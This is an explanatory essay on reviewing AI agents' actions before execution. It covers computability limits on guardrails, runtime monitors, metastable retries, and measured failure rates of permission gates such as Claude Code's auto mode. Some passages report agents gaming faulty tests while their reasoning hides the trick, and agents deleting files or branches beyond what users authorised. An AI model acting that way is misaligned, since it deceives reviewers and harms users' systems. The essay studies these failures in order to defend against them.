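The safety of an early step can depend on a later one, in which case even a complete record of the steps taken so far isn't enough to judge it. Suppose an agent decrypts a customer backup into a temporary file to repair some invoices. This is harmless if the agent deletes the file when it has finished, but if it forgets, the next program to use the machine can read the customers' financial records. The reviewer has to judge the decryption before anyone knows whether the agent will delete the file.

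*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *obligation* for a required safety step that the agent hasn't taken. It describes a real run in which an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a backup management program. The option worked and the tests passed, but the agent never added a check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login could be used indefinitely.

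They looked for such omissions in programming tasks that agents had completed with working code. Agents using GLM-5.3 left an obligation unfulfilled in 56.92% of runs and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A run could count in both groups, and another language model assigned the labels. Many of the omissions were missing protections in the code the agent wrote, like the expiry check, so the figures don't show how often agents leave secret keys or temporary files behind.

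A gate that only allows or blocks actions cannot catch an omission, because there is no action for it to check. Something has to examine the whole run before it ends, and current models do this poorly. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 240 runs checked by human experts, half of which had outstanding obligations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the obligations. Three models built to guard agents found at most 5.60%, probably because their developers trained them to spot forbidden content and actions.

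Long runs made the task harder. Among five general-purpose models, the average share found fell from 42.82% when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation to 25.48% when more than sixteen did. It also fell when several obligations were open at once. A small model that the researchers trained for this task found 57.52%, and its reminders raised the share of tasks that another agent completed both correctly and securely from 6.5% to 15.1%. About 85% of the tasks still either didn't work or weren't secure.

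### Retries that keep an overload going

In all these cases, someone with a full list of the actions, including the missing ones, could work out the harm. The harm is harder to work out when the environment's response to an action leads to more of the same action. Retrying a failed request is a good example, because it is usually the right thing to do.

Take a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. Its clients, which may be ordinary programs or agents, wait one second for an answer. If none comes, they try again, up to three times. Now the service freezes for two seconds. By the end of the first second 900 requests are waiting, and clients begin to give up and resend. In the next second 900 new requests and 900 retries arrive, so the queue reaches 2,700. The service then recovers completely and works at full speed, but with 2,700 requests ahead of it, each new arrival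 has to wait longer than one second. Its client gives up and tries again. Soon every request is being sent four times, and demand reaches

900 × (1 + 3) = 3,600 requests a second

The overload continues after the freeze ends because the service uses all its capacity answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Every request therefore fails, and every failure leads to more retries.

This happens only if abandoned requests still use capacity. If the service could discard them without using any, each second it would complete 1,000 requests that clients were still waiting for. Only 900 new requests arrive each second, not counting retries, so the backlog would shrink and the retries would stop.

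If the abandoned requests do use capacity, undoing the trigger alone won't help. Suppose the queue is full at 5,000 requests. With retries on, new traffic would have to fall below 250 requests a second before total demand dropped below 1,000. Turning retries off disrupts customers much less, and it returns demand to 900. The queue then shrinks by 100 requests a second, and after 40 seconds it is short enough for requests to succeed again.

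Engineers call such a condition a *metastable failure*, a term Bronson and colleagues coined in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* uses a nearly identical example, in which a system that can handle 11,000 requests a second receives 10,000 and clients try three times. According to *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures, and metastable ones are the rare exceptions that do not clear up by themselves. Retries and the extra work of handling errors can sustain such a failure.

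Reviewing the requests one by one would achieve very little here, because each retry is one of 3,600 in that second and has the same text as a request that would have been harmless a minute earlier. The rule that produces the retries can be controlled instead. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), identify the root cause as the loop that sustains the failure, since many different triggers can lead to the same state. For agents, this suggests limiting how often all of them together may repeat a failed call, rather than restricting individual calls.

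### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can set off a loop of its own. Suppose a navigation app predicts a delay of f minutes on a road, and drivers stay away in proportion to the prediction, so that the actual delay is

y = 30 − f/2

If the app predicts 30 minutes, because that was the delay before it existed, the actual delay is 15. If it then predicts 15, more drivers return and the delay is 22.5. The next delay is 18.75, and the forecasts eventually settle at 20, the only forecast that is still correct after drivers react to it. If drivers react more strongly, so that a forecast of f minutes leads to a delay of y = 60 − 1.5f, a forecast of 24 minutes would still come true, but an app that keeps predicting the most recent delay will never reach it. Starting from a forecast of 30, the delays are 15, 37.5 and 3.75, and the errors grow by half each time.

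Perdomo and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as *performative prediction*. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that they called a model performatively stable when its predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them, like the 20 minutes above. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both predictions that make themselves wrong and those that make themselves come true. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank.

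Testing may not reveal the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn when its predictions affect the sample of people it learns from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until someone uses it on that population. The paper also proves that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less the model can learn about the world from the results.

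The earlier calculation of a gate's least possible loss treated p, the share of harmful actions among those with the same description, as fixed, but p can change once the gate is in use. If a gate starts blocking DROP TABLE, an agent still trying to get rid of the table may empty it with a different command. Deletions then appear under descriptions that used to cover harmless actions, and the old estimate of p for those descriptions is too low. The gate's designers would need to estimate p again after the gate is in use, perhaps several times.

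### Agents that learn from their own results

Agents also respond to feedback while they work. Pan and colleagues (2024) found that when a language model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback, it can get better at satisfying the feedback while departing from what its users want. This effect is known as *in-context reward hacking*. According to *COBALT* (2026), it needs no update to the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training), because the loop of feedback and revision drives it. Feedback that is incomplete or partly wrong is enough to cause it.

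Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still behave this way. *COBALT* gave newer models programming tasks with some incorrect tests and let them revise their code in response. Even the latest models it tried often exploited the faulty feedback. Training on examples with deliberately wrong feedback reduced some of this but didn't eliminate it. Each revision can look like progress because the program passes more tests, even when the change has broken something that used to work.

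Feedback can also affect more than a single task. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) warns that if developers train later models on the results of deployed ones, the training will reinforce strategies that successfully exploited loopholes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how such strategies spread between agents as they interact. In its coding experiments, some agents submitted programs that gamed the tests, while their written reasoning omitted the trick or presented it as legitimate. A reviewer who relied on the agent's explanation would have approved the program, and other agents could then have copied it.

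## Is there a limit in principle to judging actions in advance?

A reviewer who lacks the facts will make mistakes however good its judgment is, so hidden state sets a minimum expected loss. A reviewer with all the facts may still fail if no method can work out what follows from them. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes these two failures. When a checking mechanism can't observe the events that matter, no other mechanism with the same view will do better, but a different mechanism might succeed when the first observes enough and lacks only the computing power to reach the right conclusion.

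Suppose an agent proposes to run a script that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the company's database if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The reviewer has the whole script and a full snapshot of the machine, so there is no hidden state. But whether the script ever deletes anything depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians failed to settle for more than 250 years after it was proposed in 1742. A brilliant reviewer might settle one such question, but computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, shows that no single procedure can settle them all.

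### From halting to harm

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gets this right in every case. If one existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the procedure to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then do the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. Run on its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran forever. That is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

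Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always determines correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it can't do any harm itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
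4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I, and this works for every T and I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues were writing about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, but their argument does not require R to be intelligent. The harmful act could just as well be deleting a database. The argument requires only that R can be any program, and an agent that writes and runs its own code comes close to meeting that condition.

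The paper's title overstates its theorem. The paper defines a machine as containable only if some control stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A control that never lets the machine act would prevent all harm, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of the halting result, to argue that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only traits determined by which outputs a machine gives for which inputs. Two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other a century, and Fox argues that speed is part of what people mean by intelligence. Rice's theorem alone can't show whether a trait that depends on how a machine works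 is decidable. Fox's objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the four steps above, which don't use Rice's theorem but do assume that harm counts however late it comes.

### The same limit for sequences of actions

Rice's original theorem is about the results that programs return. That fits agents poorly, since a program can wipe a disk and never return a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore prove a version for *traces* in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A program's trace is the sequence of actions it performs, whether or not it ever stops. Their theorem covers policies that depend only on a program's traces, so two programs that act identically on every input get the same verdict. If such a policy forbids some programs and permits others, no procedure can apply it correctly to every program.

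The proof resembles the previous one. Suppose the policy permits programs that never act, and pick any program q it forbids, such as one that wipes a disk. For any program e, build a new program that first simulates e running on e's own text, without taking any outside action. If the simulation ends, the new program does whatever q does, so it has the same trace as q and the policy forbids it. If the simulation runs forever, the new program never acts and the policy permits it. Anyone who could always apply the policy correctly could therefore solve the halting problem. If the policy forbids programs that never act, the same argument works with a permitted program in place of q.

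Harmful programs are easier to identify than safe ones. A reviewer who runs a harmful program in isolation for long enough will eventually see it take its harmful action. But a safe program may run forever, so the reviewer can never be sure by watching it that it won't cause harm later. Amer and colleagues prove that no procedure can approve every safe program without ever approving a harmful one.

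They also apply this to a gate on a language model's output. If the model can produce any string of text and the policy is undecidable, every gate wrongly allows or blocks infinitely many outputs. A gate that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs. This is less serious than it sounds, because the mistakes may all concern programs that nobody will ever write.

### What the theorems leave possible

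A reviewer can always decide whether a program does harm within a fixed number of steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. If the input is unknown, the reviewer can try every possible input, since the program can read only a limited amount in that many steps. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a program finishes within 100 steps, which requires trying every input of 100 symbols. With only two symbols, that is 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to try in practice even though the question is decidable.

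It is also hard to know how many steps are enough, because short programs can run for a very long time. A program that does harm only after the reviewer stops watching will pass the test. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a simple abstract computer with five states, plus a halting state, that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop. One with six states takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

Another option is to refuse whatever the reviewer can't verify, which needn't block much useful work. Some finite list of programs always covers more than 99.9% of what an agent proposes. A gate that has the correct verdict for every program on that list and blocks everything else lets no harm through and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of proposals. Amer and colleagues prove that such a gate exists for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero. But no general method produces the correct verdicts for every list,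 so someone may have to work them out case by case.

A low average error offers little protection if an attacker looks for the mistakes. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets something harmful past the gate half the time, and each success causes a loss of 100,000. The average loss is then at least 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 50 per use, however rarely the gate fails for everyone else. Refusals also carry risks. Amer and colleagues point out that a security tool might block the unfamiliar approach that someone needs to find a vulnerability.

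Developers can also restrict the programs that an agent may submit. If every program must finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, running a program settles whether it does harm. A fixed list of commands with no loops would qualify. Requiring a certain format doesn't help if programs can still compute whatever they could before. Engineers use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think these restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

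*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an alternative called *proof-carrying code*. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and the reviewer only has to check the proof, which a machine can do. A gate could require such proofs from an agent and refuse any program without a valid one. The theorems don't rule this out, because they only exclude a single procedure that works for all programs, and it may still be possible to prove a particular program safe.

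### How far the theorems apply to ordinary tool calls

Most tool calls are far from this limit. The volumeDelete request that destroyed PocketOS's database contained no loop or computation, so a reviewer would have needed only enough information to judge it in advance.

The theorems also mostly don't cover messages to people. Amer and colleagues prove that no procedure can identify every harmful message to a recipient that has unlimited time and memory and will exactly carry out any program encoded in a message. No person can do this, and Amer and colleagues note that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. It doesn't automatically cover an AI agent that reads documents either.

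Calls that run code come closer, since a shell command or a script can contain any computation. But real machines have finite memory, and many tools cut a command off after a time limit, which turns the question into the decidable one about a fixed number of steps. A limit on the length of the output also makes an exact gate possible in principle, because a finite table could list the verdict for every possible output. (No algorithm can produce the correct table for every length, so this is of little practical help.)

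The remaining obstacles are mostly the effort of checking and missing information. The reviewer may not know what a script will get when it reads the clock, downloads a package or queries a service. A script may also finish in a second but leave a scheduled job that deletes files next week, so a time limit on the command doesn't limit its effects.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that using a smartphone has not yet started a nuclear war. They doubt that a superintelligent machine would be as safe in practice, but concede that computability theory can't answer that question. For today's agents, the theorems are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a gate that is never wrong about arbitrary code. The theorems don't explain why gates fail on simple commands or show how often a gate will fail.

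### Stopping a program while it runs

Much of the difficulty disappears if the reviewer waits until the program is about to act. No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, but it is easy to check whether its next action is a deletion. Amer and colleagues show that a *monitor*, which checks each action during the run and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions. It stops every program about to take one and never interferes with any other program. To do this, the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one in time.

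The monitor doesn't remove the problem of hidden state. Its list can include volumeDelete, but it can't include "volumeDelete on a volume that somebody needs" unless the monitor can check whether anybody does. The harm can also lie in the content of something the program delivers, such as a script that it sends to another machine. The monitor then has to judge the script before it runs, which is the original undecidable problem. A second monitor on the receiving machine could stop the harmful action there.

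Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt the program. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself. A ban on leaking secrets fails this condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it.
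- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. "Every user eventually gets access" fails this condition, because access may still come however long a user has waited.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*. They require that some bad thing never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite point. Examples include limits on who may open which file and Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce Schneider's rule, the monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program the next time it tries to send a message.

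This rule would have stopped the agent that copied an API key from a log into its team's chat channel, but it would also have stopped that agent from sending a harmless report on the same outage. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system, and an agent with shell access has a great many available.

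Halting an agent is a particularly poor remedy for an omission. If an agent has decrypted a customer backup into a temporary file, halting the agent leaves the file in place. Schneider makes a similar point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

There are also some safety properties a monitor can't enforce because it doesn't control the relevant events. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it.

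### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study the *edit automaton*, a monitor that can do more than halt a program. It can also suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. By combining the two, it can hold an action back, let the program continue as though the action had gone through, and release it once the whole sequence is acceptable.

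*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) gives the example of a program that buys apples using two actions, take(n) and pay(n). The policy is that the program must pay for all the apples it takes. A halting monitor can only allow an action or halt the program. If the program begins with take(3) and the monitor allows it, the program may stop without paying. If the monitor halts the program, it may turn away a customer who was about to pay. The monitor therefore can't enforce the policy without obstructing honest customers.

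A monitor that can hold actions back can delay its decision. It holds take(3), so the shop doesn't see the action yet. If the program's next action is pay(3), the monitor releases both actions together. If the program does something else, the monitor discards the held action and issues a warning. Apples therefore never leave the shop without payment. This version is stricter than the policy requires, because it turns away a customer who takes three apples, browses for a while and then pays. Another monitor could hold the browsing as well and release all three actions when the customer pays.

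Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for a large class of policies, which they call *renewal properties*. A renewal property accepts a run that never ends exactly when the run is in an acceptable state infinitely often. The monitor must also be able to decide whether any given finite sequence is acceptable, and doing nothing must be acceptable. Renewal properties include every safety property. They also include policies built from transactions, such as the apple purchases, where a run may break the rule partway through a transaction as long as it complies at the end.

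A monitor that holds back a program's actions until they are safe to release cannot enforce every rule. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. With only one file, the monitor can hold everything from the opening to the closing. With several, a program might always open the next file before closing the previous one. It could obey the rule forever without all its files being closed at once, so the monitor would never have a safe point at which to release its actions.

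The method also assumes that the program can continue without the real effect of the action. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because nobody replies to an email they haven't received. Time-dependent actions may also have a different effect if the monitor delays them. These limits matter for staging in agent systems because agents often need the result of one call to choose the next.

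Holding an action doesn't supply missing facts. The apple monitor works because the deciding fact, payment, is itself an action the monitor can observe. Holding a volumeDelete request would allow more time, but somebody would still have to find out what was on the volume.

### Changing the program instead of judging it

Hamlen and colleagues compare monitoring with two methods that act before the run. *Static analysis* examines a program's text and accepts or rejects it, as a gate does. *Program rewriting* changes the program so that it can't break the policy, while leaving the behaviour of compliant programs the same. Each row of this table gives one policy that a method can enforce exactly and one that it can't:

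| Method | Can enforce | Can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program finishes within 100 steps | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer | The program behaves as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist | The program finishes on at least one input |

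The secret file shows why rewriting is useful. To find out whether a program reacts to the file, a reviewer would have to compare its behaviour with and without the file, which is even harder than the halting problem. A rewriter can avoid that problem by changing the operation that lists the files in a folder so that it omits the secret one. Programs that would have reacted to the file no longer can, and the rest behave as before. Railway's 48-hour delay is similar. The company changed what volumeDelete does, so it didn't have to work out which deletions were mistakes.

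With the same information, a monitor can enforce almost anything that static analysis can, because it can run the analysis when the program starts. But static analysis finds a violation before anything has happened, whereas a monitor may find it halfway through a job and have to roll back work the program has already done. Sometimes the monitor finds a violation too late to prevent it. In one of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program reports that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor can detect this violation, but both programs already have the resource. To prevent it, the monitor would have had to determine, at the time of the report, whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is another case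 of the halting problem.

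## How well does review before execution work?

Finding out how often real gates fail on ordinary commands requires measurement. The best-documented gate is auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Outside auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second AI model makes most of those decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every subscription plan by November 2026.

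### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the steps that a proposed tool call goes through:

1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own standing permissions. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
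2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project's folder without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse such changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This is a language model that gives a one-word answer on whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the call runs.
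4. **Reasoning check.** If the answer is yes, the model receives the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, chose some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this, and can do so without knowing what any branch contained, because the request was vague,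 the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
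| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check handles only calls that the filter has flagged. It can release those calls but can't block others, so adding it could only reduce false blocks and increase misses. Among the 10,000 calls, false blocks fell from about 850 to about 40.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be 9.4% to 29.7%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might also be more likely to miss those.

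The earlier formula for expected loss shows when the reasoning check is worth having. It raises the miss rate by 10.4 percentage points and lowers the false-block rate by 8.1. With p as the share of harmful actions, L as the loss from a missed harm and B as the loss from a needless block, the check reduces the expected loss only if

0.081 × (1 − p) × B > 0.104 × p × L

If L is 2,000 times B, as in the first example, the condition holds only if fewer than one action in about 2,570 is harmful. Anthropic says that after a false block the agent usually has to retry only once, which makes B small and the condition harder to meet. But in a session with 300 reviewed calls, the filter alone would needlessly block about 25, enough to hand control back to the user, whereas the full process would needlessly block about one.

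In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes improved its performance overall.

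### Are people better reviewers?

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

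The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. But the commands were plainly dangerous to anyone who read the prompt, so the study measured attention and not the ability to judge actions whose harm depends on hidden state. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people might read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The classifier allowed 11% of commands that an attentive person should have recognised as dangerous.

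People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably about the quality of the plan rather than safety. The agent also writes its plan before it has learned much about the system, so careful review of plans can't replace a check on the actions that follow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

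For many users, however, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. All the sessions had been flagged by its safety system and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

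These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the system flags harmless ones. If 24 sessions of each kind contained serious harm, and the system flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

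Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the comparisons, although outside firms did some of the work. Independent researchers have found much worse results on harder tasks.

### When the request leaves out the limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. Many of the requests were vague about which items the agent could touch, and each system contained similar items that were off limits. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that affected something off limits. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous.

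Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. For example, an agent that couldn't find the command for cancelling a job deleted the job's entry from jobs.json instead. The simulation probably exaggerates this gap, because files in the project folder stood in for the live system, but some real projects do keep the settings of live systems in such files. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

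*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' gates allowed between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Codex's gate approved 93% of these actions and 90% of the permitted ones, so its approval gave almost no information about whether an action was permitted.

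Replacing the gate's model with a stronger one didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so false blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

The explanation is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of old experiment files. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this. The missing fact was what the user would permit, and a more capable model couldn't have read it anywhere. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the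 gates judge the same actions again:

| Gate | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentences came from the answer key, so these are best-case results. Real users would have to foresee which limits matter. Still, stating the limits takes very little effort and helps the agent as well as the gate. When the agents received the same sentences at the start of a task, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

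### When the harm depends on the state

The requests in *OSGuard* are harmless and can all be completed safely, but the state of the desktop computer makes some ways of completing them dangerous. For example, a user asks an agent to upload the changes in a project, but the project's folder also contains a secret key in a file called keys.txt. Another user wants to remove YouTube pages from the browser's history, which includes two unrelated pages with "youtube" in their addresses.

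The benchmark first tests gates on 324 single actions. The gate sees the current screen and labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 79.9% of them correctly. However, only 58 of the 324 actions came from tasks with added dangers like these, and its accuracy on those was 50.0%.

The same model then served as the gate for an agent on 45 full tasks. Without the gate, the agent completed all 45 but did harm in 17 (37.8%). With the gate, it did harm in 15 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. In one of the two tasks where harm no longer occurred, the gate led the agent to a safe solution, and in the other it halted the agent. The gate also halted a run that had been safe without it, so the number of tasks completed safely stayed at 28.

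Some of the harms are mild, such as overwriting an old exported file with a new one of the same name. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may interpret what is on the screen better. But they would still have no information about a keys.txt file that isn't on the screen.

A cleaner test keeps the request and the command the same and changes only the hidden fact. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs `make clean && make`, which should delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

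The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a harmless twin. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without any gate. (Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so it might do somewhat better or worse with Anthropic's own model.) A model trained as a guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the harmless twins.

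A stricter reviewer prevented more harm but couldn't tell dangerous tasks from their harmless twins either. When it read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. The full conversation made it more likely to block either version, so harm fell to 17.6% but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the same model predicted the command's effects from the files the command refers to, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It could tell the two versions apart only when it saw what the command had done in an isolated trial run.

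### Which mistakes gates make

Gates also make mistakes when they have most of the relevant facts. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge agents' actions and then sorted its errors by hand. To keep it from judging by appearances, they had trained it partly on pairs of records that were identical up to one step, where one continued safely and the other harmfully, and on harmless tasks that used the same tools.

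On five sets of test cases, the model made 307 false blocks and 268 misses. In 43.6% of the false blocks, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose. In another 25.7%, the record contained something suspicious, such as a planted instruction, but the agent had handled it safely. In a further 20.8%, the model mistook clumsy work for danger. So the model relied heavily on appearances despite its training.

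The misses had more varied causes. The model failed to recognise a malicious purpose in 19.8% of them. Three other causes each accounted for 17.5%: misunderstanding what a tool does, overlooking a breach of authorisation or privacy, and failing to follow a risk across several steps. Most of the rest involved planted instructions that were harmful only in context. These shares come from one model on test sets full of attacks, and some test cases were finished records rather than actions awaiting approval. In ordinary office work, malicious requests would probably account for a smaller share of the misses.

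A single accuracy figure can hide a strong bias towards one verdict. In the same paper, a guard called AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would have blocked most legitimate work. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model of the same size, had the opposite bias, correctly classifying 98.9% of safe cases but only 22.2% of unsafe ones.

### How much should the gate be shown?

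When a gate fails because it lacks a fact, the obvious remedy is to supply that fact, and Anthropic has done this for two common cases. The command `git reset --hard` throws away changes that a programmer hasn't yet saved in version control, so auto mode's classifier now receives a list of those changes before the command runs. Before an agent uploads code, auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another. Both facts are useful enough to justify the extra work of reading the state.

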